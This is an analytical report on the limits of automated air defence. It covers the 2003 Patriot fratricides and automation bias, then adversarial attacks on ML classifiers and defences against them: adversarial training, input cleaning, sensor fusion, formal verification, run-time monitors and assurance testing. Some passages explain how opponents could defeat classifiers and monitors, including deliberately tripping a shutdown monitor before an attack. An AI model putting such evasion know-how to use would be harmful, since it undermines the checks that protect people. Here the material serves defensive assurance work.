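The most quoted figure from 2003 is that 18 per cent of Patriot engagements were fratricides, meaning attacks on friendly forces. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes the Army Research Laboratory study that produced this figure. US units carried out 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* counts three fratricides in 12 engagements, apparently by including the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire. With so few engagements, two out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2 and 52 per cent.

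The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each enemy missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights. If each flight and each missile counts as one decision, Patriot and its crews were right 99.995 per cent of the time, yet nearly one in five of their targets was friendly. The same base-rate effect makes most of a classifier's alerts false when threats are rare.

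None of these figures shows how many errors the crews caught, because nobody has published the number of wrong labels that appeared on their screens. There were certainly more than two. CBS quotes a US Army report that Patriot units in various places saw ballistic missiles that did not exist. The computers usually corrected these mistakes themselves. Robert Riggs, a reporter travelling with Patriot units, also told CBS that a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, once ran into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" If that warning prevented a launch, a person caught the machine's error, but the incident is not included in the 18 per cent, which counts only engagements that went ahead.

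The board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and made eight confirmed interceptions and one probable one. The board blamed the fratricides on three shortcomings. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the early-warning aircraft did not share a reliable air picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control.

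### What the reviewer knows

A person reviewed the engagement in the Tornado's case, at least on the British account, in which the crew decided to fire, but not in White's case, where an officer gave an order without knowing, or without remembering, that it would cause a launch. A system can therefore fire without anybody having decided that it should, even with a person in command. Hawley writes that developers of air defence systems have long had to provide "positive human control", a term nobody has clearly defined, and that in practice little more than "a warm body" at the controls has been enough.

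The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little information beyond the computer's label and the missing IFF reply. The computer also used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for recognising hostile missiles, so the missing reply gave the crew hardly any independent evidence that the label was right. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis on the accident, that the battery relied on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which failed. The radio relay would not have helped during the engagement, because messages took too long to pass through it.

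In White's case the crews seemed to have plenty of confirmation. Suppose the odds that a track is a missile are 1 to 100, and a battery's report is 20 times more likely if the missile is real. One report raises the odds to 1 to 5, or a probability of 17 per cent. A second, independent report raises them to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If the same interference produced both reports, the second leaves the probability at 17 per cent. The soldiers could not easily tell whether the reports were independent. On Postol's hypothesis, they treated reports caused by a single fault as independent confirmation.

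An operator who confirms an interceptor drone's target from the drone's own video sees the same picture that the learned model used. The operator can catch a mistake if the picture shows something the model didn't use, such as the shape of a wing, but the video doesn't show whose aircraft it is.

### How long the reviewer has

The British board says the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to engage, while Hawley's 2007 study gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points. The board's figure seems more reliable, because the board had statements from American witnesses and specifically examined the crew's decision.

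A minute would probably have been enough if the crew had waited. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and engage early, which makes sense against a real anti-radiation missile, since a crew that waits to see whether the classification changes may be killed. The time a reviewer has therefore depends partly on doctrine. A commander could give crews more time by accepting a greater risk to the battery.

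Operators of newer weapons can have much less time to catch an error. In the last six seconds or so before an interceptor hits a Shahed head-on, the interceptor's operator can notice an obvious mistake on the screen but has almost no time to consult anyone.

### Why crews trust the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory thought this bias had contributed to both shoot-downs. Their study began after Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

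Hawley traces the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode, which engineers adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war the risk of hitting one would have seemed acceptable. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where its rules were much more likely to misclassify something. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode, but changed its mind after Patriot appeared to do very well against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. A congressional investigator, Joseph Cirincione, later told CBS that the best evidence supported only two to four interceptions out of 44.

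Automation also changed the operators' job from carrying out each engagement themselves to mostly watching the computer do it. Hawley argues that people are bad at watching for a rare fault, because staying alert when nothing happens is hard mental work. They also lose track of the situation when they aren't handling it, so they need time to catch up before they can intervene sensibly. The longer the system works without trouble, the fewer checks they make.

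An operator who has watched the computer label thousands of friendly aircraft correctly has good evidence that it is usually right. But a crew about to fire needs to know how often the computer is right when it reports a missile. With 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, those reports can be right far less often than its labels overall, and ordinary shifts give crews almost no experience of how reliable they are.

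Training made operators less likely to catch the machine's errors. The Army's own inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. The Army taught operators to carry out procedures quickly and assessed them on that. The British board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

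Hawley had a personal interest in this explanation. He had warned against automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and he says a member of the Army's inquiry told him the paper had predicted everything. However, the British board and the Defense Science Board both reported that the Army trained operators to trust the system. Exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002 also support him. According to CBS, Patriot crews with simulated missiles had trouble with friendly fire, and in one case they would have shot down four F-16s flying together. The exercises show that the errors were repeatable, but not whether they came from the system mislabelling aircraft or from crews accepting its labels uncritically.

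The Tornado's loss is weaker evidence of automation bias than Hawley's account suggests. To show that bias was the cause, investigators would need to find that the crew ignored evidence against the label, and this crew had almost none. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules of engagement. A thoroughly sceptical crew with the same screen might also have fired. The board's remark about the changing flight path is the best argument that scepticism would have saved the aircraft, because a sceptical crew would have been more willing to wait.

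In White's case, the Army's inquiry judged that there had been enough evidence to abort after the launch and recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order. Hawley considers this hindsight. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Hawley's remedies

Hawley sets three requirements for using such systems prudently. Users have to accept that the system makes mistakes, and build trust through experience of the particular situations in which it works. Operators need expertise gained by practising on difficult cases over a long time. Developers have to test early versions with skilled operators while they can still change the design, instead of leaving most testing until the system is nearly finished.

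The Army adopted some of this. It replaced keeping launchers on standby with a setting called Weapon Safe. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, explains that this setting requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. Returning a launcher to ready no longer also gives it permission to fire. The Army also tried a larger battalion command post, because it no longer thought that two people in a van could manage engagements alone. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught operators how to question the computer's labels.

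It is hard to tell how much this helped, because no public figures compare the error rate before and after the changes. During a 2006 test of new Patriot software, Hawley's team found that simulated fratricides were still far too frequent. The test unit had not been trained well enough, so the result reflects the whole arrangement of people and equipment more than the software. The team later ran a training demonstration in which soldiers from a Patriot unit repeatedly practised hard cases, and it judged the results positive. The Army bought more training equipment but did not reorganise its courses. It also kept moving people to new posts before they had become experts, which takes several years. In 2017 Hawley wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

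The Defense Science Board expected that operators with more control would prevent fratricides. Hawley also supports giving them more control, but he writes that reliable supervision of a complex automated system may be an unreasonable thing to expect of anyone. If he is right, more control will achieve little unless the Army also gives operators better information and years of practice.

### When a human decision costs lives

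A person who can stop wrong shots can also stop right ones. Human review is worthwhile if

wrong shots prevented × cost of a wrong shot > real threats let through × cost of a miss.

If more sceptical crews in 2003 had spared both friendly aircraft but also refused to fire at one of the nine ballistic missiles, they would have saved three airmen. The overall result would have been better if that missile had fallen in the desert, but possibly much worse if it had hit a crowded camp, and commanders were also worried about chemical warheads.

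Delay has the same effect as refusal if the threat arrives first, and in a saturation attack each review takes time the crew need for the next missile. Hawley criticises Patriot but thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large ballistic missile attack. He says operators can also trust a system too little and interfere when they should leave it alone.

After White's death, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own specific permission for every shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, and Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The units launched no more missiles during the campaign, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. Luckily, they also had no more ballistic missiles to stop, so the records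 of 2003 show no harm from the policy, though it could have done great harm.

People also misidentify aircraft when no computer has mislabelled them. The F-16 pilot was warned that a radar had locked on to him, but he himself concluded that it was hostile. The crew of USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets in 2024 and, according to Marine Corps Times, targeted a third without firing. Hawley cites the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an earlier warning that Patriot's developers should have studied. These cases show that a person's judgement can't serve as the standard of correctness. To justify human review, testers would have to compare the errors of the machine alone, the person alone and the two together, on the same tracks and with the same time limit. Nobody has published such a comparison for Patriot.

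### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

People can control a weapon in at least three ways, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts in time.

| Form of control | What the person does | If the person does not act in time | Patriot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Authorises each shot | The weapon holds its fire, and a real threat may get through | Semi-automatic mode, Weapon Safe |
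| Veto | Watches and can stop a shot | The weapon fires, perhaps at a friendly aircraft | Automatic mode |
| Limits set in advance | Decides beforehand where, when and at what the weapon may fire | The weapon follows the limits, good or bad | Classification criteria, safe return corridors |

Requiring an operator to approve each engagement, often called control "in the loop", suits a sky with many friendly aircraft and few threats, as over Iraq in 2003. In a mass missile attack, no crew could review the missiles one by one, so it suits the situation better to let the operator veto engagements, which is called control "on the loop". Patriot's automatic mode gave operators a poor veto, because they had few points at which they could influence the engagement.

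A compromise that requires approval for shots at aircraft but allows automatic fire at ballistic missiles can fail when the computer mislabels an aircraft as a missile, because the track then gets the least human checking. The batteries involved in White's death were set up in roughly this way, with automatic mode switched on for ballistic missiles, and failed for this reason. A learned classifier would have the same problem if its label determined whether anyone had to approve the shot.

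People can set limits in advance calmly, with time to consult others, but those limits fail if they depend on a wrong label. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriot crews were shooting at aircraft at all, since the coalition controlled the airspace. He called for much more restrictive rules of engagement if the system couldn't tell a missile from an aeroplane. A rule against shooting at aircraft would not have been enough, because the crews believed they were shooting at missiles. Rules based on location don't depend on the label. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, where a battery would hold its fire however the computer classified a target, although an opponent who learns the route can use it too.

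Once a drone has lost its radio link, the operator can control it only through limits set before launch on how far it may fly, how long it may search and whether it may attack without a link. Setting these limits is also a human decision, and the operator can make it carelessly. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but an operator who draws a search area around a road full of civilian traffic exercises that judgement badly.

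Several people could have prevented the shot at the Tornado more easily before its flight than the crew could during it. McCarthy notes that battalion headquarters could have sent the battery narrower criteria over the slow radio relay for the crew to type in by hand. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning work for every kind of IFF failure. With that warning, the airmen would have known to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

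## Technical safeguards and their limits

Operators catch only some of a machine's errors, so engineers also try to make the errors rarer or less harmful. They can change how a model is trained, check its input, compare several sensors, prove properties of its outputs, or have another program take over when something looks wrong. The public evidence comes mostly from image datasets, a research boat and a prototype collision-avoidance system, so applying it to air defence requires judgement.

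### Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal numbers, θ, to lower its average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst small change to each example:

choose θ to minimise the average of [max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)], subject to size of δ ≤ ε.

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem described earlier. The training program computes an adversarial example against the current model, corrects the model's answer to it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

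*Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) gives results for a standard set of very small images. An ordinary classifier got 94 per cent of the unaltered images right, but none under a strong attack called PGD. A classifier trained on PGD examples got 54 per cent right under PGD and did about as well against several other attacks, but it got only 7 per cent right under one called Carlini-Wagner.

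That 7 per cent illustrates the main objection to adversarial training. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a review for TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues assessed published defences without testing them. They point out that developers can't know every adversarial example a model will meet, so they have to choose a representative selection and keep renewing it. They still count adversarial training among the most prominent defences, because it can greatly increase resistance and developers can add it during routine retraining.

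Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary input. In a test on small pictures, accuracy on unaltered ones fell from 94 to 86 per cent. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the most robust published image classifiers with ordinary ones, and finds that even the top ten in each category are between 4.6 and 15.1 percentage points less accurate than the median ordinary model. One likely reason is that a model trained this way learns to ignore any cue that a small change could alter, including useful ones. This could be a serious problem for a radar classifier, because the rotor lines that distinguish a drone from a bird are faint.

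### Cleaning and checking the input

Developers can also clean the model's input instead of changing the model. GuardAI, an EU-funded project described by Pikoulis and colleagues, is developing defences for small onboard computers. Its VisionGuard software uses a network trained to remove noise from pictures, and this should also remove any faint pattern an attacker has added. VisionGuard takes as few as 30 steps per picture, compared with about a thousand for the standard version of this method.

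On aerial images, an undefended classifier was right 87 per cent of the time on unaltered pictures and never under PGD. With VisionGuard, it was right 63 per cent of the time under attack but only 71 per cent on unaltered pictures. If a share q of all pictures is under attack, then

accuracy without cleaning = 87 × (1 − q)

accuracy with cleaning = 71 × (1 − q) + 63 × q

Cleaning every picture therefore improves the total only if more than about one picture in five is under attack. A commander might accept a lower total if the attacked pictures show the most important targets.

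Speed is another obstacle. On a small computer suitable for a drone, VisionGuard took 7.6 seconds to clean one high-resolution portrait photograph, and a slimmed-down version took 3.1 seconds. A P1-SUN interceptor at top speed flies about 270 metres in 3.1 seconds.

VisionGuard's most impressive result also came from the portrait test. Under an attack designed to get through the cleaning step, the classifier was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent with the slower standard method. Pikoulis and colleagues attribute the difference to VisionGuard's masking of the gradient, the information that shows an attacker how to change each pixel. Brink and colleagues warn against relying on this kind of protection. Newer attacks get around it, and an attacker may be able to prepare the pattern on a substitute model. A better attack might therefore remove much of VisionGuard's advantage.

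GuardAI has a separate method for patches. It looks for regions that influence the detector unusually strongly, outlines them and fills them in to match their surroundings. In pictures of people with one patch, it undid 86 per cent of successful attacks and spoiled 1 per cent of clean pictures. In pictures of everyday objects, several of which had patches, it undid only 37 per cent. It also can't restore what a patch covers. When the project's researchers digitally placed plain grey squares on objects in drone footage, a detector's average precision fell from 99 to 17 per cent. The squares had no computed pattern, so they probably worked mainly by covering small objects.

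Software can also flag a suspicious input instead of repairing it. Feature squeezing, for example, runs the model on the original picture and on a copy with fewer colours and less fine detail. Ordinary pictures usually get similar scores both times. An adversarial pattern often depends on detail that the copy lacks, so a large difference in scores is a warning sign.

To detect unfamiliar inputs, developers can use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and then rebuilds it. After training on ordinary recordings, it rebuilds similar ones well and strange ones badly:

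unfamiliarity = size of (input − rebuilt input).

The developers choose how unfamiliar an object must be before the software flags it. If new types of attack drone are rare, most flags will be for harmless objects, as with a classifier's alerts. A flag doesn't show whether the object is hostile, since a rare bird can be as unfamiliar as a new drone. The software may also fail to flag a decoy that closely imitates a familiar object.

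Many defences look stronger in their inventors' tests than in later ones. Brink and colleagues cite defensive distillation, a training method that seemed promising until other researchers defeated it with stronger attacks. They conclude that defences lag well behind attacks, and that a realistic aim is to make an attack require more resources than it is worth.

### Combining sensors

Combining sensors, known as sensor fusion, means an opponent has to deceive several of them at once. It helps more when the sensors fail for different reasons.

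Suppose a radar and a camera each miss 5 per cent of targets, and the system reports a target if either detects it. If their errors are independent,

both miss = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent.

Now suppose that a ridge hides the target from both in 2 per cent of cases. Each sensor still misses 5 per cent overall, so in the other 98 per cent of cases each misses about 3.06 per cent. Then

both miss = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 2.1 per cent.

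The pair misses about 21 of every 1,000 targets instead of two or three, although each sensor's own miss rate is unchanged. Adding a third sensor with the same miss rate behind the same ridge would reduce the number missed only from 21 to 20. Adding a microphone on the far side of the ridge that also missed 5 per cent of targets, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to about one.

Shared causes of failure can be hard to notice. Two sensors may depend on the same clock or power supply, and two classifiers may have been trained on the same mislabelled recordings. A camera that is aimed only where the radar directs it will also miss every target the radar misses.

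Requiring two sensors to agree before the system reports a target reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more targets. Suppose the sensors' errors are independent, and each sensor misses 5 per cent of targets and wrongly reports 2 per cent of harmless objects. If a report from either sensor is enough, the system misses 0.25 per cent of targets and wrongly reports almost 4 per cent of harmless objects. If both must agree, it misses 9.75 per cent of targets and wrongly reports only 0.04 per cent of harmless objects.

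Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested fusion as a defence with data from an uncrewed boat near Plymouth. The boat had a radar, a camera and a receiver for AIS, the radio signals in which ships broadcast their identity and position. A separate detector processed each source. The software then checked whether other sources showed the same object, whether the positions matched, and whether details such as size agreed. Each check raised or lowered the detector's confidence by a fixed amount, but never above 1 or below 0. For example, with an adjustment of 0.3 per check, a detection that starts at 0.7 and fails all three checks ends at 0.

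Loss here is the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth, where 1 means a real contact and 0 a false one, so a lower loss is better.

| Attack | Loss without fusion | Loss with fusion | Loss with best other defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | 0.121 | Not tested |
| Small changes across the image | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (image compression) |
| Patch in the camera image | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199 (adversarial training) |
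| One false radar or AIS contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | Not tested |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | Not tested |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | Not tested |

The abstract reports reductions of up to 35 per cent for the first kind of attack, which aimed at the radar and AIS detectors together, and up to 100 per cent for patches and false contacts. Ordinary JPEG compression, however, reduced the loss from the first attack by 61 per cent, although Walter and colleagues reasonably object that compression can erase small, distant objects. The 100 per cent figure for false contacts applies only when there is a single false contact. The reduction was 20 per cent with three and 29 per cent with five, perhaps because some false contacts appeared to confirm one another.

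These results may not apply well to air defence, because every attack in the study created a false contact and none hid a real one. The software defeated the patches mainly because no radar or AIS contact matched them. A small attack drone may also appear on only one sensor, and it won't broadcast its identity, so the same checks could reduce its score to zero. An opponent could then cast doubt on a correct report from one sensor just by hiding from another.

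The study also assumes that radar is very hard to deceive. That may be reasonable for civilian shipping, but an army has to expect jamming and false echoes. Comparing sensors should still help air defenders reject some false tracks, particularly if they respond to a missing match by looking again rather than dismissing the track.

### What mathematicians proved about ACAS Xu

Tests can show only that a model withstood the inputs somebody tried. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input within stated limits. For a classifier f and a recorded input x, the usual aim is to prove local robustness:

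f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ of size ≤ ε.

If the proof succeeds, no attack within that limit can change the answer, even one that nobody has invented yet, but the original answer may still be wrong.

Researchers have studied this most closely on ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, too large for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). A proposed replacement uses 45 neural networks totalling about 3 MB. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The output is one of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

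Each network has 300 nodes that each compute a weighted sum of earlier results and output it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. With two cases per node, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to check separately.

A program presented in *Reluplex* (2017) avoids checking most of them. It describes the network and a forbidden result as a set of mathematical constraints, then searches for an input that satisfies them all. If no such input exists, the forbidden result can't occur. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to image networks, explains that the search may temporarily break the max rule at some nodes and repair it later. The search examines a node's two cases separately only if necessary, and often it isn't. For example, if z = 2a − b, with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, then z is always between 1.2 and 1.8, so the node can only pass it on.

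Ten safety properties have become a standard test for such programs. Each applies to a particular region of inputs, as *UR4NNV* (2024) describes. One requires the network to advise a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 further regions. The proofs ruled out all wrong advice in 125 of them and only particular kinds of wrong advice in the other 52.

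These proofs cover single decisions, but an encounter consists of many, and each turn changes the next input. Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analysed whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice immediately and an intruder that flew straight. They rounded speeds, headings and positions to a grid, which left a finite number of inputs to check. Then they worked backwards from every near-collision, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart at the same height, to see whether it could follow from a safe start.

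Bak and Tran usually found a failure within a minute, and the original networks failed in the same situations without rounding. In one, the drone was already moving clear of the other aircraft's path when the network turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one seconds before the near-collision, just as the measured direction jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction. Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the failure. If so, it was partly due to how engineers represented the angle.

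The researchers could prove only the rounded version safe, and only for some speeds. One proof covered every intruder speed for a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second (about 1,100 to 1,320 km/h), which is at least roughly six times the speed of a Shahed. Another covered slow flight, but only for one fixed pair of speeds, 200 feet a second for the drone and 185 for the intruder. These results concern an early prototype of ACAS Xu and don't show that later versions are unsafe. Proofs for whole encounters are also possible in simpler cases. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports them for two example systems modelled on early versions of the ACAS X family.

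The analysis was useful even though the proof failed. In batches of 1.5 million simulated random encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near-collisions when the aircraft started at the same height and 0.07 when they started at different heights. Most batches with different starting heights therefore contained none, so simulation alone could easily have missed the networks' failures in those conditions.

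Camera classifiers are much harder to verify. A 640 by 480 pixel colour picture contains 921,600 numbers, while an ACAS Xu network takes only five as input. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), written at the aviation company Xwing, finds that current methods don't scale well to large vision networks. It adds that some requirements, such as good performance in any weather, are difficult or impossible to state formally. Snow changes many pixels greatly, so a proof about small changes to a clear picture doesn't cover it.

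A ten-minute flight at 30 frames a second produces 18,000 pictures, and probably none of them will be within ε of a picture from the test set. No useful classifier can be robust around every possible picture, because it has to change its answer somewhere between a clear drone and a clear bird, and there a tiny change to the input will change the label. Proofs are probably more useful for small components with few inputs, such as the program that keeps an interceptor away from other aircraft.

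### Monitors and fallbacks

When engineers can't rule out errors, they can add a run-time monitor to catch some of them during use. It can check whether the weather is within the operating envelope, whether the input resembles the training data and whether an object's label keeps changing. It can also apply simple physics, for example by rejecting the label "quadcopter" for an object flying at 500 km/h. Engineers can write many of these checks as ordinary rules, which are easier to inspect than a second learned model.

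In *Software-Defined Defence*, a paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) expect such monitoring to let a system lose some functions gradually instead of failing altogether. They also argue that methods proven in civilian industry still need testing under adversarial conditions. Gariel and colleagues list building the monitor and evaluating it as separate steps, which makes sense because a monitor can make errors too.

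Whether a monitor helps depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose a classifier misses 20 of 1,000 hostile drones. A monitor notices 14 of those 20 errors, but also raises the alarm on 49 of the 980 drones that the classifier got right. The fallback therefore has to deal with 63 drones, and the other 6 get through unnoticed:

total missed = 6 + 63 × share that the fallback gets wrong.

| What happens after the monitor's alarm | Hostile drones missed out of 1,000 |
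|---|---|
| No monitor | 20 |
| A backup method that is right 90% of the time | about 12 |
| A backup method that is right 70% of the time | about 25 |
| The system holds its fire | 69 |

In this invented example, the backup must be right at least 78 per cent of the time or the monitor does more harm than good against hostile drones. That may be difficult, because the cases that set off the monitor are likely to be harder than average. A backup that shares the classifier's camera or training data may fail on the same drones. The table leaves out friendly aircraft, which holding fire would protect.

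A civilian drone can often hover, return or land when its software becomes unreliable. These fallbacks are riskier in war. Returning requires a position, which jamming may have made unreliable, and landing within the opponent's reach lets them capture the aircraft and its AI model. An interceptor with a warhead also has to come down somewhere if it breaks off its attack. Still, a crew can usually accept losing a reconnaissance flight.

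A remotely piloted aircraft can land if something goes wrong, but an air defence system that stops firing leaves the site it defends exposed until something else takes over. The restrictions on Patriot after Lieutenant White's death left sites exposed in this way, although no more ballistic missiles came.

A more gradual fallback can keep part of the defence working. If the classifier becomes unreliable, the radar can go on tracking and the crew can still send people to shelter. The system could require human approval for each shot, use written rules for the clearest threats, or pass the target to a neighbouring unit with different sensors. Holding fire is often the best choice near a civilian airport in peacetime but may be the worst in a mass attack, so commanders need to choose fallbacks for different situations beforehand. The crew also need to know when the system has switched to a fallback,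 just as the Tornado's crew needed a warning that their IFF had failed.

A fallback can also make an attack easier. Brink and colleagues describe monitors that shut a model down when its behaviour looks suspicious. An opponent who knows what triggers the shutdown can send something strange enough to trip the monitor, then send attack drones while the system is holding its fire, without having to make them look like birds.

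## What assurance requires

Better training, extra sensors and monitors can make errors rarer, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular system is good enough to use. An assurance case supports that decision. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes how the Pentagon should build one. Five of its seven authors worked in the Pentagon's AI office. Under this framework, the case has to support the top-level claim that, within its defined scope, the system will do what it is meant to do, without unacceptable risk, for as long as it is in service. The system counts as assured only when the people responsible for it have enough confidence in that claim and have accepted the case.

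### A case for one classifier

Suppose the depot in the first example has a classifier that labels radar tracks and advises an operator, who makes every decision to fire. An outline assurance case, with invented figures, might look like this.

| Part of the case | For the depot's classifier |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 7 misses fewer than 1 in 100 attack drones and raises at most ten false alarms a day, and operators make fewer wrong decisions with it than without it |
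| Operating envelope | One radar model with fixed software, listed drone types, distances of 0.5 to 5 km, wind up to 30 knots, no snow |
| Data | Source, date, site and label of every recording, with known gaps |
| Held-out tests | Flights, drone types and sites absent from training |
| Adversarial tests | A red team (testers who act as the opponent) with a copy of the model |
| Operator trials | The same tracks with and without the classifier, including some wrong labels |
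| Monitoring in use | Daily alarm counts, and a search for missed drones in other sensors' records |
| Triggers | Events that suspend the classifier or require renewed approval |

Gariel and colleagues want developers to set the envelope by listing every outside condition the system may meet and how often they expect each one. Crews also have to be able to tell when they have left it. They can measure the wind, but they can't easily check a condition such as "clutter similar to the training data".

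Users have run into trouble before by taking an AI system outside its operating envelope without noticing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, describes a case involving Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in aerial pictures, whose early training data came from Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, users tried to follow refugees with Maven and found it of little use until they added pictures of Ukraine.

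Gariel and colleagues would prefer an independent party to collect the data for the final test. At a minimum, they want separate flights and a way of checking that no test image was used in training.

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) also warns about systems that influence their own training data. At the depot, this could happen if the crew checked only the tracks that the classifier flagged. The drones it missed would never be labelled correctly, so each new version would learn from data that lacked them.

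### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose the classifier recognises every attack drone in n independent trials. Its true miss rate p could still be above zero, because the chance of n clean trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Testers need about 300 trials without a miss to support a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 100, and about 3,000 to support fewer than 1 in 1,000. One miss in n trials raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 4.7 ÷ n, and two misses raise it to about 6.3 ÷ n.

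A good classifier can easily fail such a test. One that misses 1 drone in 200, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a miss. If the testers plan 630 trials and allow up to two misses, a pass would support the same claim, and this classifier's chance of passing rises to about 39 per cent.

The trials also have to be independent, which images from one flight are not. If a classifier got every image right in a test set as large as White and colleagues' training set, with 3,631 drone images from 115 flights, counting images would put the bound at 0.08 per cent, while counting flights would put it at 2.6 per cent. The truth lies somewhere between, depending on how closely errors within a flight go together:

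effective trials = images ÷ (1 + (images per flight − 1) × correlation).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,631 images are worth about 220 independent trials, and the bound is about 1.4 per cent.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If 30 of the 300 trials took place in rain, the bound for rain alone is about 10 per cent. A claim of robustness has to hold in every condition, so covering eight combinations of weather and distance with the same bound takes about 300 clean trials in each, or 2,400 in all. Few armies could fly that many for one classifier, so a sound assurance case will often need a narrower envelope or a weaker claim.

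False alarms are much quicker to measure because harmless tracks are plentiful. A radar that records 8,000 an hour collects 192,000 in a day, although many may come from the same few roof fans and flocks of birds.

### Why the bound lapses

Retraining changes the model's internal numbers, so the old trial results apply to a classifier no longer in use. At Helsing's pace of one update every two weeks, 300 fresh trials for each version would require about 21 flights a day. Developers can replay old recordings instead, but a recording stops being an independent test once they have used it to train or choose the new version.

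Repeated attempts weaken the evidence too. Suppose a company trains ten versions, each with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 100, and tests each on 300 fresh flights. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck with no misses, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the company reports only the successful version, the buyer sees 300 flights without a miss and wrongly concludes that the miss rate is below 1 in 100. A sealed test set helps only if whoever holds it also records every attempt.

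An opponent also invalidates the bound by seeking out the worst conditions, because random trials estimate the average miss rate across conditions. Suppose the classifier always fails when a drone comes low along one valley, and 1 in 1,000 test flights takes that route. Three hundred random trials then have a 74 per cent chance of producing no misses. An opponent who discovers the valley can send every drone through it, raising the miss rate to 100 per cent.

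A red team also looks for the worst case, and its attempts are not a random sample, so no version of the 3 ÷ n bound applies to them. The team should report what it knew about the model, what it could alter, how long it worked and everything it found. If it found nothing in two weeks, a successful attack is hard for a team with those skills and that much time. The National Academies committee also wants testers to make a model fail through a simulated backdoor, to see whether the run-time monitor detects the failure.

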